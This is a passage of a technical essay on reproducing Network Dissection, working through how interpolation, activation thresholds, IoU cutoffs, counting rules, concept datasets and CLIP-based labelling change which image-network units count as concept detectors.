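With bilinear interpolation, a unit that responds far above its threshold gets larger patches than one that barely exceeds it, while nearest-neighbour interpolation gives both patches of the same size. Bicubic interpolation can produce values outside the range of the original map. The original repository contains a bicubic function, but the scoring program calls only the bilinear one.

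A re-implementer therefore needs to know the interpolation method and the anchors. Citing Network Dissection may not be enough, because later researchers have adapted the procedure. *Net2Vec* (2018), which tests whether single filters encode whole concepts, used a "slightly modified" version of the method for the masks in its opening figure. Anyone comparing those masks with the 2017 ones should first find out what changed.

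Some newer methods, including *UPLiFT* (2026), LoftUp, JAFAR and AnyUp, train a network to enlarge activation maps. *UPLiFT* uses a second feature map to guide how it combines neighbouring values. Such methods can produce much finer maps than bilinear interpolation. In dissection, however, a mask might follow a dog's outline closely because of the trained upsampler rather than the unit. The resulting IoU would measure the unit and upsampler together, so it couldn't replace a score from the 2017 method.

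### What a displacement does to the IoU

Suppose that a unit's mask is a square of 64 by 64 pixels and matches the concept mask exactly, so the IoU is 1. If a different anchor rule moves the unit's mask by 16 pixels both horizontally and vertically, the two squares share 48 by 48 pixels:

IoU = 48² / (2 · 64² − 48²) = 2,304 / 5,888 = 0.39

A shift of this size is realistic. It is close to the difference between the two corner conventions at the edge of a 7 by 7 map, and only slightly more than the shifts for GoogLeNet and ResNet. For squares of side s and a displacement d in both directions, the general formula is

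IoU = (s − d)² / (2s² − (s − d)²)

With d = 16, larger squares lose much less:

| Side of both squares | IoU after the shift |
|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 0.14 |
| 64 pixels | 0.39 |
| 128 pixels | 0.62 |
| 192 pixels | 0.72 |

The mismatch occurs along the edges of a region, and a large region has less edge relative to its area. Whole-image labels, such as textures and scenes, have no edges inside the picture, so a shifted mask stays within the labeled area unless part of it moves out of the frame. A port with different anchors should therefore change the counts of objects and parts more than those of textures and scenes. The two corner conventions should also differ less for objects in the middle of a photograph, where their anchors nearly coincide.

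The example doesn't carry over to real units, because their masks don't match the concept even before the shift. Take a concept region of 160 by 160 pixels and a unit that is active on a patch of 40 by 40 inside it. The IoU is 1,600 / 25,600, or 0.0625, which is high enough for the unit to count as a detector. If the patch is in the middle of the region, a shift of 16 pixels leaves it inside and the IoU doesn't change. If the patch is in a corner and moves 16 pixels outwards in both directions, only 24 by 24 pixels still overlap, the IoU falls to 0.022 and the unit no longer counts as a detector. If the patch starts partly beyond the corner, a shift inwards raises the IoU.

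A displacement can therefore add detectors as well as remove them, so the net effect on a count has to be measured. This takes little work, since a researcher can enlarge one set of saved activations with both methods, keep the same thresholds and compare the labels unit by unit. ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet are the best networks for this test. VGG-16 can serve as a control, because its original anchors and half-pixel centres nearly coincide, so any large difference would point to another cause.

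## Activation thresholds, tallies and counting rules

After enlarging the activation maps, a dissection program determines which pixels are active, adds up their overlap with each concept and turns the scores into a count. The 2017 papers cover these steps in a few sentences. The released code fills in the details, but its programs don't all have the same default settings, and its plotting scripts count concepts differently from the papers.

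### How the code finds a unit's threshold

To save memory, Bau and colleagues estimate the threshold for a unit's top 0.5% of activations from a sample rather than sorting all its values, which number 10.7 million for a unit in AlexNet's conv5. Their program reads the activations once and keeps a limited number of values per unit. When a buffer fills up, the program sorts it and keeps every second value, which then counts as two. At the end, it writes a table of levels for each unit, from highest to lowest. According to a comment in the main script, the table has 1,000 levels, in which case the threshold is the sixth from the top.

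According to a comment in the single-unit version of this estimator, it is accurate to about 0.1% of all values. The nominal 0.5% could therefore be anything from 0.4% to 0.6%, although the same error would be negligible for a median. This range is close to the worst case, and most thresholds should be more accurate. A re-implementation can avoid the error by sorting the values, which take up only 43 MB for one conv5 unit and can be sorted on an ordinary computer. Its scores may then differ slightly from the published ones because its thresholds are more accurate.

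The code computes the threshold from the coarse activation map and applies it to the enlarged one. The 0.5% therefore refers to grid cells, and the share of active pixels can be higher or lower. Take a single cell above the threshold whose neighbours are all zero. If r is the threshold divided by the cell's value, bilinear interpolation produces an active patch with an area of

4 · (1 − r + r · ln r)

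grid cells. A cell that exceeds the threshold by 25% (r = 0.8) gives a patch of only 0.09 cells, while a cell at three times the threshold gives one of 1.2 cells. A unit with many weak, isolated responses can therefore be active on far fewer than 0.5% of pixels.

The papers define a unit's mask as the pixels where the enlarged map is greater than or equal to the threshold, but the released code includes only pixels above it. This makes no difference for most units. After a ReLU, however, a unit that is positive at fewer than 0.5% of positions has a threshold of zero. The released code then marks only the pixels with positive values, while new code that follows the papers' formula would mark every pixel in Broden.

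A unit whose mask covers every pixel would pass as a detector. Every pixel in Broden has one of eleven colour names, so the most common colour covers at least an eleventh of the dataset, and the mask's IoU with that colour is at least 0.09. Even a dead unit, which never responds to any image, would get a label and a respectable score if its mask covered everything. When many units are labelled with the same colour or the same very common object, the thresholds are the first thing to check.

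### An active share of 0.5% or 1%

The main script passes a share of 0.005 to `labelprobe.py`, the program that adds up the overlaps. That program's own default is 0.01, and the description at the top of the file also mentions a cutoff of .01. A user who runs it by hand without setting the share therefore doubles the number of active values. The name of the saved file shows which share was used, with "tally-005" for 0.5% and "tally-01" for 1%.

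The original team later deliberately changed the share of values that counts as active. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) applies a new version of dissection to a VGG-16 trained on Places365 and to an image generator. It sets each unit's threshold so that the top 1% of its values exceed it, using values from the bilinearly enlarged map, so the 1% refers to pixels. "Network Dissection" in a later paper's methods section could refer to either version, and their active shares differ by a factor of two.

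Several later researchers have kept the 2017 setting. Chormai and colleagues set the threshold at the 99.5th percentile, which also selects the top 0.5% of activations. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), which uses dissection to examine individual channels, keeps both the top 0.5% and the IoU cutoff of 0.04. *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (2021), which labels units with logical combinations of concepts instead of single words, also uses 0.005.

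The 2020 paper found 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours in conv5_3 of VGG-16, 93 in total. Chormai and colleagues counted 96 and 102 in the same layer of their two networks, but their totals include scenes and textures, which the 2020 breakdown doesn't list. Without those, their totals are 61 and 64. The 2020 paper also used a network trained on scenes and took its concept masks from a segmentation model, so the difference in totals doesn't measure the effect of the threshold.

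### The highest IoU a unit can reach

The active share limits the IoU. Suppose a unit is active on a share q of the pixels and a concept covers a larger share g of the same pixels. The overlap can't be larger than q and the union can't be smaller than g, so

IoU ≤ q / g

The unit reaches this limit only if all its active pixels lie inside the concept. With q = 0.005, the limit for a concept that covers 12.5% of the pixels is 0.005 / 0.125 = 0.04, which is the cutoff for counting a unit as a detector. No unit can be a detector for a larger concept, however accurate it is. With q = 0.01, this is true only of concepts that cover more than 25% of the pixels.

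For smaller concepts, the same quantities determine how accurate a unit has to be. If a share p of its active pixels lies inside the concept, the IoU is pq / (q + g − pq). Setting this to 0.04 gives

p = 0.04 · (q + g) / (1.04 · q)

| Pixels the concept covers | Highest IoU, q = 0.5% | Active pixels needed inside, q = 0.5% | Highest IoU, q = 1% | Active pixels needed inside, q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
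| 0.1% | 0.20 | 5% | 0.10 | 4% |
| 1% | 0.50 | 12% | 1.00 | 8% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% | 0.20 | 23% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 81% | 0.10 | 42% |
| 20% | 0.025 | impossible | 0.05 | 81% |

In the first row, the concept is smaller than the active area, so the limit is g / q instead of q / g. This limit excludes very rare concepts. At q = 0.5%, a concept has to cover at least 0.02% of the pixels. If 30,000 images had object labels and an object appeared in only ten of them, it would have to fill 60% of each of the ten. At q = 1%, it would have to fill more than the whole of each image. A looser threshold therefore makes the rarest concepts harder to match and the most common ones easier.

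These limits depend on the unit's active share in the images that count for the concept's category, which can be far from 0.5%. Broden has 47 textures with about 140 images each, so at most about 6,600 of its 63,305 images have texture labels. A unit that was active only on those images would have an active share of almost 5% in them. This is one reason whole-image labels such as "striped" can pass the cutoff.

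Colours don't have this leeway, because every image has colour labels. The eleven colours cover 9% of the pixels on average, so one or more of them could easily cover over 12.5% and be impossible to detect at the 2017 setting. The published counts fit this explanation. Chormai and colleagues found one colour in each of the four layers they dissected, while Bau and colleagues found eight in conv5_3 at the 1% setting of 2020. Zhou and colleagues also observed that some units switched to "brown" under a looser threshold, which fits too. The difference between one colour and eight is weak evidence, though, because the networks and the source of the masks also differ.

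### Which images enter the union

The released code follows the 2017 rule that restricts the sums to images with a label in the concept's category. It adds the unit's active pixels in those images to the concept's pixels and subtracts the overlap.

For example, a unit might be active on 10,000 of a concept's 50,000 pixels. In total, it might be active on 60,000 pixels in images labelled for the concept's category and on 100,000 pixels in all of Broden.

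- With the restriction, the IoU is 10,000 / (60,000 + 50,000 − 10,000) = 0.10.
- Without it, the IoU is 10,000 / (100,000 + 50,000 − 10,000) = 0.071.

Leaving out the restriction can only lower a score. Colour scores stay the same, but texture scores can fall sharply because about nine tenths of Broden has no texture labels. Suppose a unit is active over 0.5% of the dataset's area, the equivalent of about 317 whole images. Of these, 60 fall within the texture photographs, including 15 within the 140 striped ones. The unit's IoU for "striped" is 15 / 185, or 0.081, with the restriction and 15 / 442, or 0.034, without it. A re-implementation without the restriction would therefore lose many texture detectors but keep the colour detectors, which could be mistaken for a property of the network.

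The restriction applies to whole images rather than individual pixels, so if people labelled only one chair in a photograph, the unlabelled rest of the picture still counts against a unit that is active there. The code has a switch for counting each unit's overlap with a whole category, which would make it possible to ignore unlabelled pixels. Bau and colleagues left it off, noting in a comment that the approach "does not work that well".

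Later papers print different versions of the sums:

| Work | Active share | Images in the sums |
|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues, 2017 | 0.5% of grid values | those with a label in the concept's category |
| Chormai and colleagues | 0.5% of grid values | those that contain the concept |
| *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* | 0.5% of activations | no restriction given |
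| Bau and colleagues, 2020 | 1% of pixels | all validation images |

The 2020 version doesn't need a restriction, because a segmentation model labels every image for every concept. It is unclear what the restriction should be for logical combinations, because a label such as "water and blue" mixes an object with a colour, and the two categories cover different sets of images. A printed formula may leave out a rule that the code applies, so anyone trying to match the results of one of these papers should check its code.

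Users of the original code can measure the effect of the restriction without rerunning it. For each unit, the results file lists the best label in each category, along with the concept's pixels, the overlap and the unit's active pixels in the images counted for that category. Since all images have colour labels, the active pixels listed for the colour category are the unit's total for all of Broden. Using that total in the IoU formula for a listed object or texture label gives the label's IoU without the restriction. This checks only the scores of the listed labels, because a different label might come first without the restriction.

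### Whether the tally loses small overlaps

A table of overlaps for 2,048 units, 1,197 concepts and 63,305 images would have 155 billion cells, nearly all of them zero, so the code instead stores a list for each image with room for 2,048 entries. Each entry holds a unit, a label and the number of pixels they share, in that order. Two comments in the code give a different order, but the program that reads the list uses this one. The list also holds the total active pixels of each unit and the total pixels of each label, which the program uses to compute the union.

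A list of this length may be too short for the last layer of ResNet-152, which has 2,048 units. If each active unit overlaps with eight of an image's 15 labels, it needs nine entries, one for its total and eight for its overlaps. The list is then full at about 226 active units, which is 88% of the units in AlexNet's conv5 but only 11% of those in the ResNet layer.

An average image could plausibly reach 226 active units in ResNet-152. The network's activation maps have 49 cells each, so if 0.5% of cells are active, the layer averages about 500 active cells per image. If each active unit has two active cells, an average image has about 250 active units, enough to overflow. If each has four, the average is about 125, and only images with far more active units would overflow. Overflow should be rare in AlexNet.

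`labelprobe.py` sets the length of the list, but a function in another file, `intersect.py`, fills it and determines what happens when it is full. The description in `labelprobe.py` mentions tallying the "top 500" overlaps, which suggests that the function keeps the largest ones, although 500 doesn't match the current setting. If so, it would keep most of the totals, because a unit's total is at least as large as any of its overlaps. It would drop small overlaps, and in wide layers the scores for small objects and parts would be too low. If the function instead stopped when the list was full, the entries lost would depend on the order in which it processed the units.

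The published ResNet counts may therefore be missing some overlaps, but the code's comments and settings don't prove it. Unused entries contain zeros, so a user can check by counting the images whose lists have no unused entries. If there are no such images, the limit had no effect. Otherwise, the user can double the list length with the main script's `--tallydepth` option, which increases the file from about 1.5 to 3.1 GB, and compare the labels.

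### Three ways to count the same scores

Once every unit has its scores, the program still has to turn them into a number of unique detectors. Take four units with the following best labels in each category:

| Unit | Object | Part | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | dog, 0.09 | head, 0.05 | |
| B | dog, 0.06 | | striped, 0.05 |
| C | | head, 0.045 | |
| D | | | striped, 0.039 |

Under the top-label rule in Bau et al. (2017), units A and B count for "dog", C counts for "head", and D misses the cutoff, so there are two unique detectors. The code that draws the bar graph for a layer's report counts the same way.

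The script that plots all the networks side by side, `plot_semantics.m`, counts the distinct concepts in each category and adds up the counts. A unit can now count once in every category where its best label scores above 0.04. A contributes "head" as well as "dog", and B contributes "striped", for a total of three.

Its companion, `extract_csv.m`, prepares the numbers for plotting and stores an overall figure in front of the six categories. The variable's name suggests a total of unique detectors, and a leftover comment on the same line lists the unique counts that it was apparently meant to add up. The line instead adds up the number of detectors in each category. A and B count for objects, A and C for parts, and B for textures, so the total is five, which is more than the number of units.

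| Counting rule | Unique detectors |
|---|---|
| Top label of each unit, as in the paper | 2 |
| Distinct concepts in each category, added up | 3 |
| Overall column of `extract_csv.m` | 5 |

The category rule never gives a lower count than the paper's rule, because a unit's top label is also its best label in that label's category. The count in the overall column is always at least as high as both. The plotting script ignores that column, so the error doesn't affect its charts, but someone who looks up an exact count in the data file could easily pick the wrong number.

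The category rule matters more for reproduction. According to the repository's instructions, the plotting script draws its chart of unique detectors from stored results for the conference paper's networks. If this script produced the paper's bars, they follow the category rule rather than the rule in the text. A re-implementation that kept only the top label would then get lower totals, even if every IoU matched.

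The object counts from the workshop paper could have the same problem. Under the category rule, the ImageNet AlexNet's 21 unique object detectors would include objects from units whose top label is a part or texture. Chormai and colleagues give each unit only its top label, so their 31 and 38 objects for VGG-16 may not be strictly comparable with the AlexNet figure or ResNet's 75. The three networks would still rank in the same order unless the paper's rule removed about half of ResNet's 75 objects.

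The code counts "skyscraper" the scene and "skyscraper" the object as separate labels. Scene names carry the ending "-s" internally, and the scripts remove it only for display. If a word without this ending belongs to two categories, the code assigns it to the one where it covers more of the dataset.

Another program, `graphprobe.py`, plots the share of units in each layer that are detectors. Its default cutoff is 0.05, although the main script sets it to 0.04. It reads the scores from the finished web page instead of the results file. If that page rounds to two decimals, as MIT CSAIL's published pages do, a score of 0.036 becomes 0.04 and meets the cutoff. For the conv3 layer with 101 detectors and 23 near misses, the graph would show 32% of the units as detectors instead of 26%.

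### The dispute over the 0.04 cutoff

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, finds that dissection provides only weak evidence that single units represent human concepts. He calls the IoU cutoff of 0.04 surprisingly low and objects that Bau and colleagues don't explain it. He adds that even the best units they display have an IoU of only about 0.30, and that only a small fraction of ResNet's units exceed the cutoff.

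The complaint is justified, since the conference paper gives no reason for the cutoff. The claim about ResNet doesn't fit the team's own workshop paper, where 858 units of the ImageNet ResNet are object detectors, or 42% of the layer if it has 2,048 units. Freiesleben also describes the cutoff as highlighting the same regions "in 4% of cases", but IoU is a ratio of areas rather than a success rate, and even a unit whose active pixels all lie inside the concept can score as low as 0.04.

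Bau and colleagues' 2017 statement that the ranking of networks stays the same at other cutoffs doesn't answer this criticism, which came six years later and concerns a different question. If the statement is true, 0.04 is a reasonable cutoff for comparing networks, but it doesn't follow that a unit with an IoU of 0.04 for "dog" deserves to be called a dog detector. For a concept that covers 1% of the pixels, almost nine tenths of such a unit's active pixels can lie outside the concept (see the table of required accuracies).

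Freiesleben's deeper objection is that overlap alone doesn't show that a network uses a unit for the concept. He asks for evidence that removing the unit damages the network's performance on that concept, and considers the effects in an earlier removal study too small. In the 2020 paper, which has stronger results, Bau and colleagues identified the four units in VGG-16 that most reduced its ability to recognise ski resorts when removed individually. Dissection had labelled them as detectors of snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing all four reduced accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the 20 most important units reduced it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 scene classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

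This makes it hard to dismiss the labels as accidental. But the researchers chose the units by their effect on a scene class, not by their label, so the experiment doesn't test whether a typical unit with an IoU just above 0.04 matters for its concept. They also found that units with higher IoUs tend to be important to more classes, which supports using IoU as a graded measure but doesn't justify any particular cutoff. Their best example, unit 150, has an IoU of 0.09 for "airplane", more than twice the cutoff. A threshold on its strongest response separates airliners and warplanes from other ImageNet classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Gale and colleagues' results for "bus" show that other units with good scores do worse.

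Any fixed cutoff makes reproduction harder, mainly because a small change in IoU can cause a larger change in the count. The 23 near misses in the conv3 layer have scores between 0.035 and 0.04. Raising every score in the layer by 14% would turn all of them into detectors and increase the number of detectors by 23%. If the near misses are spread evenly over that range, adding just 0.001 to every score would add about five detectors, and that change would be too small to see in scores reported to two decimals.

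The number of unique detectors changes less predictably. If a layer has ten dog detectors, losing one doesn't change the count, but a concept whose only detector scores 0.041 can drop out of the count because of a tiny error. In the example with four units, raising D from 0.039 to 0.041 increases the count under the paper's rule from two to three, because "striped" becomes a unit's top label for the first time. The category rule still gives three, since B already contributes "striped".

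Testing other cutoffs takes almost no extra work because the results file contains the scores of all units, including those below 0.04. Anyone who repeats the measurement can publish the counts at 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 under both the paper's rule and the category rule. Doing this for several networks would test the 2017 claim that the ranking doesn't depend on the cutoff.

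## Where the concept labels come from

Most of the concept masks in the 2017 work come from people who outlined and named things in photographs. If the outlines, names or photographs change, the same unit can get a different score or a different name, even though the network hasn't changed. Later methods take the masks from a segmentation network, or skip masks and use another model to label the units.

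### Rebuilding Broden

The safest way to reproduce the 2017 counts is to download the finished Broden, because its label files contain the result of every decision in the merge. The build script applies the same merging rules, but its output also depends on which copies of the source collections the user obtains. No published comparison of a rebuilt Broden with the released one seems to exist, so the effects described here follow from the rules and arithmetic.

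Rare classes are the most likely to change when Broden is rebuilt. A class with exactly ten images, the minimum for Broden, disappears if the script fails to read one file. A unit that had matched this class then gets its second-best label or none. A newer edition of a source collection could also add a class by raising its count from nine images to ten. If the rebuild renumbers the classes, one missing class can shift the numbers of others, and matching old and new results by number would then pair the wrong names.

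Merging synonyms matters more, because it affects common concepts too. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, dissected one network separately with two of Broden's sources, and the same unit came out as "autobus" with ADE and "bus" with Pascal. Suppose a rebuild fails to merge these two names, and a unit is active on 1,000 pixels:

| Concept | Concept's pixels | Shared with the unit | IoU |
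|---|---|---|---|
| "autobus" alone | 500 | 50 | 0.034 |
| "bus" alone | 500 | 50 | 0.034 |
| Both merged | 1,000 | 100 | 0.053 |

The unit counts as a bus detector only if the names "bus" and "autobus" are merged. A unit with a stronger response would pass the cutoff either way, but without the merge, two such units could be counted as two unique detectors, one for each name.

Merging too many labels can also remove a detector. If 60 of a unit's 1,000 active pixels fall within an armchair class of 400 pixels, its IoU is 60 / 1,340, or 0.045. If the rebuild adds 400 pixels of office chairs to the class, where the unit is inactive, the IoU falls to 60 / 1,740, or 0.034.

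Before running any network, a user could catch most of these problems by comparing the rebuild's class list and its image and pixel counts for each class with those of the released Broden.

### Masks from a segmentation network

The 2020 version of Network Dissection takes its masks from a segmentation network, which assigns a concept to each pixel, so the probe images need no labels. But as *CLIP dissect* points out, training that network still requires labeled images, and the method can only find concepts that network was trained on. Anyone repeating the measurement also needs the segmentation network's checkpoint and its preprocessing.

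Errors by the segmentation network can raise scores as well as lower them. For example, a concept might cover 1,000 pixels while a unit is active on 200, half of them on the concept and half on something that looks similar. With accurate masks, the IoU is 100 / 1,100, or 0.09. If the segmentation network also labels the 100 lookalike pixels as the concept, the IoU doubles to 200 / 1,100, or 0.18. Two networks trained on similar photographs could plausibly share such mistakes.

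*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) compares human masks with those of six segmentation models. Five are open-vocabulary models, which accept any list of words and give each pixel the word that fits it best. The sixth, Mask2Former, can label only the concepts in COCO, its training dataset. The network studied is a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, with 512 units in its last convolutional layer. The probe images come from ADE20K, the full name of the ADE collection in Broden.

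Their labels differ from those of 2017 in two ways. A label can combine up to three concepts, as in "(cat AND white) OR dog". And instead of one threshold per unit, a clustering algorithm sorts each unit's activations into five ranges, from the lowest (cluster 1) to the highest (cluster 5), and each range gets its own label. The table gives averages over the 512 units:

| Source of the masks | IoU, cluster 1 | Active pixels inside the label, cluster 1 | IoU, cluster 5 |
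|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.219 | 35% | 0.070 |
| Mask2Former | 0.215 | 34% | 0.065 |
| MasQCLIP | 0.112 | 14% | 0.075 |
| SCAN | 0.202 | 30% | 0.082 |
| SED | 0.206 | 31% | 0.081 |
| CAT-Seg | 0.212 | 33% | 0.079 |
| OpenSeed | 0.226 | 37% | 0.064 |

In cluster 1, four of the five open-vocabulary models have an IoU between 0.202 and 0.226, within 8% of the human figure. MasQCLIP's is only 0.112, but the lower score can't be attributed to the choice of segmentation model alone, because MasQCLIP is also the only one that includes a "background" concept by default. Every pixel it labels as background is unavailable to the other concepts, which fits the low share of active pixels inside its labels.

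Cluster 1 also gives little information about what a unit responds to. La Rosa and Gilpin note that for such low activations, the search often returns a default label. The default was "building" with human masks and "person" with their main model, CAT-Seg.

Cluster 5 is closer to ordinary dissection, which also uses a unit's strongest activations. The averages for Cluster 5 range from 0.064 to 0.082, with the human masks at 0.070. The large standard deviations, about 0.04, measure how much units differ from each other. Every row covers the same 512 units, so a gap of 0.01 between two rows is probably not due to chance.

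Labels can differ even when the averages are similar. The labels from CAT-Seg's masks and from human masks shared 86% of their concepts in cluster 1 and 91% in cluster 2, but only 82%, 70% and 56% in clusters 3 to 5. The agreement is therefore worst for the strongest activations, where the labels matter most. Some differences are harmless, such as a unit labeled "CD player" with human masks and "video player" with CAT-Seg. Others are errors, such as upright tanks that CAT-Seg labeled as arcade machines.

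La Rosa and Gilpin sorted the mismatched concepts by how often they appear in the same images. For 12% of all concepts, they attributed the mismatch to differences in how finely the two sources divide things, such as mountain and hill. Another 17% were pairs that often occur together, and 19% were pairs that rarely or never do. A large part of the disagreement is therefore more than a choice of synonym. Yet the 100 people in their user study rated both sets of labels equally well aligned with the units' active regions (3.53 out of 5), so a human rating wouldn't have revealed the difference.

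The paper's main results table lists an IoU of 0.130 for CAT-Seg in cluster 3, but the appendix lists 0.105. The right target is almost certainly 0.105, because the main table's entire row for cluster 3 repeats the row for cluster 2. Reproducing the results also requires the final word list, since the method lets users add words after looking at the first results. Each pixel gets only one word from the list, so adding "shop" can take pixels away from "building" and change the scores of units that have nothing to do with shops.

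### Different probe images

Changing the photographs can have a larger effect than changing who labels them. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran NetDissect Lite on a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, once with 19,733 images from ADE and once with 10,103 from Pascal. They compared the 123 units that passed the 0.04 cutoff with both. Five of them show the range of outcomes:

| Unit | Label from ADE | IoU | Label from Pascal | IoU |
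|---|---|---|---|---|
| 386 | autobus | 0.067 | bus | 0.200 |
| 318 | computer | 0.079 | TV | 0.251 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | TV | 0.086 |

When the concept collection changes, unit 386's label keeps its meaning but its score triples, while unit 239's label changes from pool table to horse. Of the 123 units compared, 60 (49%) have very different labels according to the paper's main text, and 69 (56%) according to its appendix. The exact figure depends on who judges, because pairs such as "bed" and "bedclothes" could be judged similar or very different. Units that passed the cutoff with only one collection disagree by definition, but the comparison leaves them out.

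Dissection sets each unit's threshold from its activations on the images the user supplies, which helps explain such changes. Unit 239 will therefore be active somewhere in Pascal even if Pascal has hardly any pool tables, and its label will then describe whatever else best matches its activations.

The same unit might also respond to both pool tables and horses. Ramaswamy and colleagues reject this possibility because only 7 of the 69 units scored above 0.04 for both of their labels. But a unit can't score well for a concept that is nearly absent from the images. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images (about 1,200) and 0.5% of the ADE images (about 100). A unit that responded equally to dogs and sofas could easily be labeled a dog detector in one collection and a sofa detector in the other, and fail this test.

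La Rosa and Gilpin provide a second measurement. They took 50 units of their Places365 network and labelled them with several datasets that have human masks. The average IoU in the highest cluster varied by a factor of two:

| Probe dataset | Average IoU, cluster 5 |
|---|---|
| ADE20K with 847 classes | 0.098 |
| COCO-Stuff | 0.078 |
| Pascal-Context with 459 classes | 0.077 |
| Mapillary Vistas (street scenes) | 0.053 |
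| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 0.050 |

This spread is wider than the 0.064 to 0.082 range for different segmentation models on the same images. The datasets differ in both vocabulary and photographs, so we can't separate the effects of the two from this table. A longer list of concepts tends to raise the best score, because the search has more candidates.

An extreme mismatch can produce labels that look absurd. When La Rosa and Gilpin probed a bird species classifier with ADE20K, some of its units were labeled "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. They call these labels hallucinations because neither concept matters for telling birds apart. A simpler explanation may be that such a unit is left over from earlier training, since researchers often start a bird classifier from ImageNet weights and ImageNet has a class for pool tables.

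Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they retrained the network's final layer on each collection to imitate the original network's predictions. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of those predictions on ADE and 63.7% on Pascal, so ADE is the better stand-in for Places365. The order might be different for an ImageNet network, because ImageNet photographs usually centre on one object. Matching the 2017 counts still requires Broden, because they were computed on it.

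### Resampling the probe images

Even without a switch to other photographs, a label may depend on which images happened to be in the collection. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured this with a bootstrap, a standard statistical technique:

1. Draw images at random from the probe dataset until the sample is as large as the original. The same image can come up more than once, so each sample misses about 37% of the images.
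2. Label every unit using only this sample.
3. Repeat this 100 times and count how often each unit gets each label.

Oikarinen and Weng applied it to Network Dissection and to their own method, *CLIP dissect*, which uses CLIP to choose words. The first two columns of figures show how often the most frequent label appeared, averaged over units. The last two show how many different labels it took to cover 90% of the runs.

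| Network | Top label, Network Dissection | Top label, *CLIP dissect* | Labels needed, Network Dissection | Labels needed, *CLIP dissect* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 66.9% | 2.08 | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 51.2% | 1.34 | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 53.7% | 6.99 | 5.61 |

The first row is the most relevant here because the ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet. If a unit gets its most common label in a share p of runs, the chance that two runs give it the same label is between p² and p. With an average share of 79.2%, two resampled runs of Network Dissection should agree on 63% to 79% of the units. On ConvNeXt-Base, a newer convolutional network, they would agree on at most 28%. If the averages include units with an IoU below the cutoff, whose best label means little, the labels of units above the cutoff may be more stable than these figures suggest.

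None of this variation should appear in a re-run on the released Broden, because the images are fixed. The variation roughly indicates what to expect from a subset of Broden or a new collection of similar photographs, but it understates the effect of a different kind of collection, since a bootstrap sample of ADE never contains a picture from Pascal.

Yan and colleagues also prove a guarantee. For each unit, they add labels to a set, starting with the most frequent, until the set covers at least 95 of the 100 runs. If the right concept is not in the set, it can have won at most five runs. That is unlikely if the concept has a reasonable chance of winning each run. Even with a one-in-ten chance, it would win five or fewer of 100 independent runs only 6% of the time.

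The guarantee rests on two stated assumptions. The right concept has to be in the list of candidates, and its true similarity to the unit has to exceed that of every other concept by some margin. The required margin follows from how precisely the probe images measure the similarity. For IoU, the measured value lies within r of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ, where

r = √(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

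and m is the number of images in which the unit is active or the concept is present. To cover all candidates at once, δ has to be the accepted error per run divided by the number of concepts, and the margin has to be 2r.

For Broden's 1,197 concepts, an error probability of 50% per run and m = 5,000, r is 0.029 and the margin is 0.058, which is larger than the detector cutoff. A margin of 0.01 would require about 170,000 images, over two and a half times as many as Broden has. Labels can be stable at smaller margins because the formula covers the worst case and treats each image as a single observation, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for typical dissection scores.

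The proof also assumes that the 100 runs are independent, a condition that is harder to meet because they all use the same images. If a collection has many horses and almost no pool tables, all 100 runs may return "horse". The formula for the guarantee also differs between the main text and the appendix, with the probabilities of a right and a wrong run swapped, so anyone who wants to calculate the guarantee should rederive the formula.

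The bootstrap is still worth running because it takes little time. The network processes each image only once. For *CLIP dissect* with Broden's concepts, computing the activations took 212 seconds, and the 100 repetitions added 65. With a list of 20,000 words, the activations took 278 seconds, and the repetitions added 349. The original dissection code stores pixel counts for each image, so a user could resample them without rerunning the network, provided the activation thresholds stay fixed.

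### Choosing words with CLIP

*CLIP dissect* (2022) needs no masks. CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, which turn a photograph and a matching caption into similar lists of numbers. The method uses this to find the word that best fits the images a unit responds to:

1. CLIP processes every probe image and every word in a list. For each pair, the program multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products. The result is a table with one row per image and one column per word, with high values where the word fits the image.
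2. The network under study processes the same images. The program averages each unit's activation map, which leaves one number per image and unit.
3. A similarity function compares the unit's numbers with each column of the table, and the unit gets the word with the highest result.

Labelling five layers of a ResNet-50 this way took under four minutes, compared with more than four hours for Network Dissection. The averaging in step 2 discards where in the image the unit was active, so the scores have no equivalent of the 0.04 cutoff, and the number of distinct words can't be used as a count of unique detectors.

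The default similarity function, SoftWPMI, is the least obvious part. It takes the 100 images that activate the unit most and converts CLIP's values for each image into probabilities p(t | x), which add up to 1 over the word list. The score of word t is

Σ ln(1 + w · (p(t | x) − 1)) − λ · ln p(t)

The sum runs over the 100 images. The weight w falls from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the last, so one unsuitable image cannot rule out a word. The term p(t) measures how well the word fits the images of an average unit in the layer, so the function penalises words that fit everything. The constant λ is 1.

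A small example shows the effect of the penalty. It uses three images, weights of 1 and two of the words in the list:

| Word | p(t \| x) for the three images | Product | p(t) in the layer | Product / p(t) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.4, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.005 | 12 | 2.5 |
| grass | 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 3 | 1.1 |

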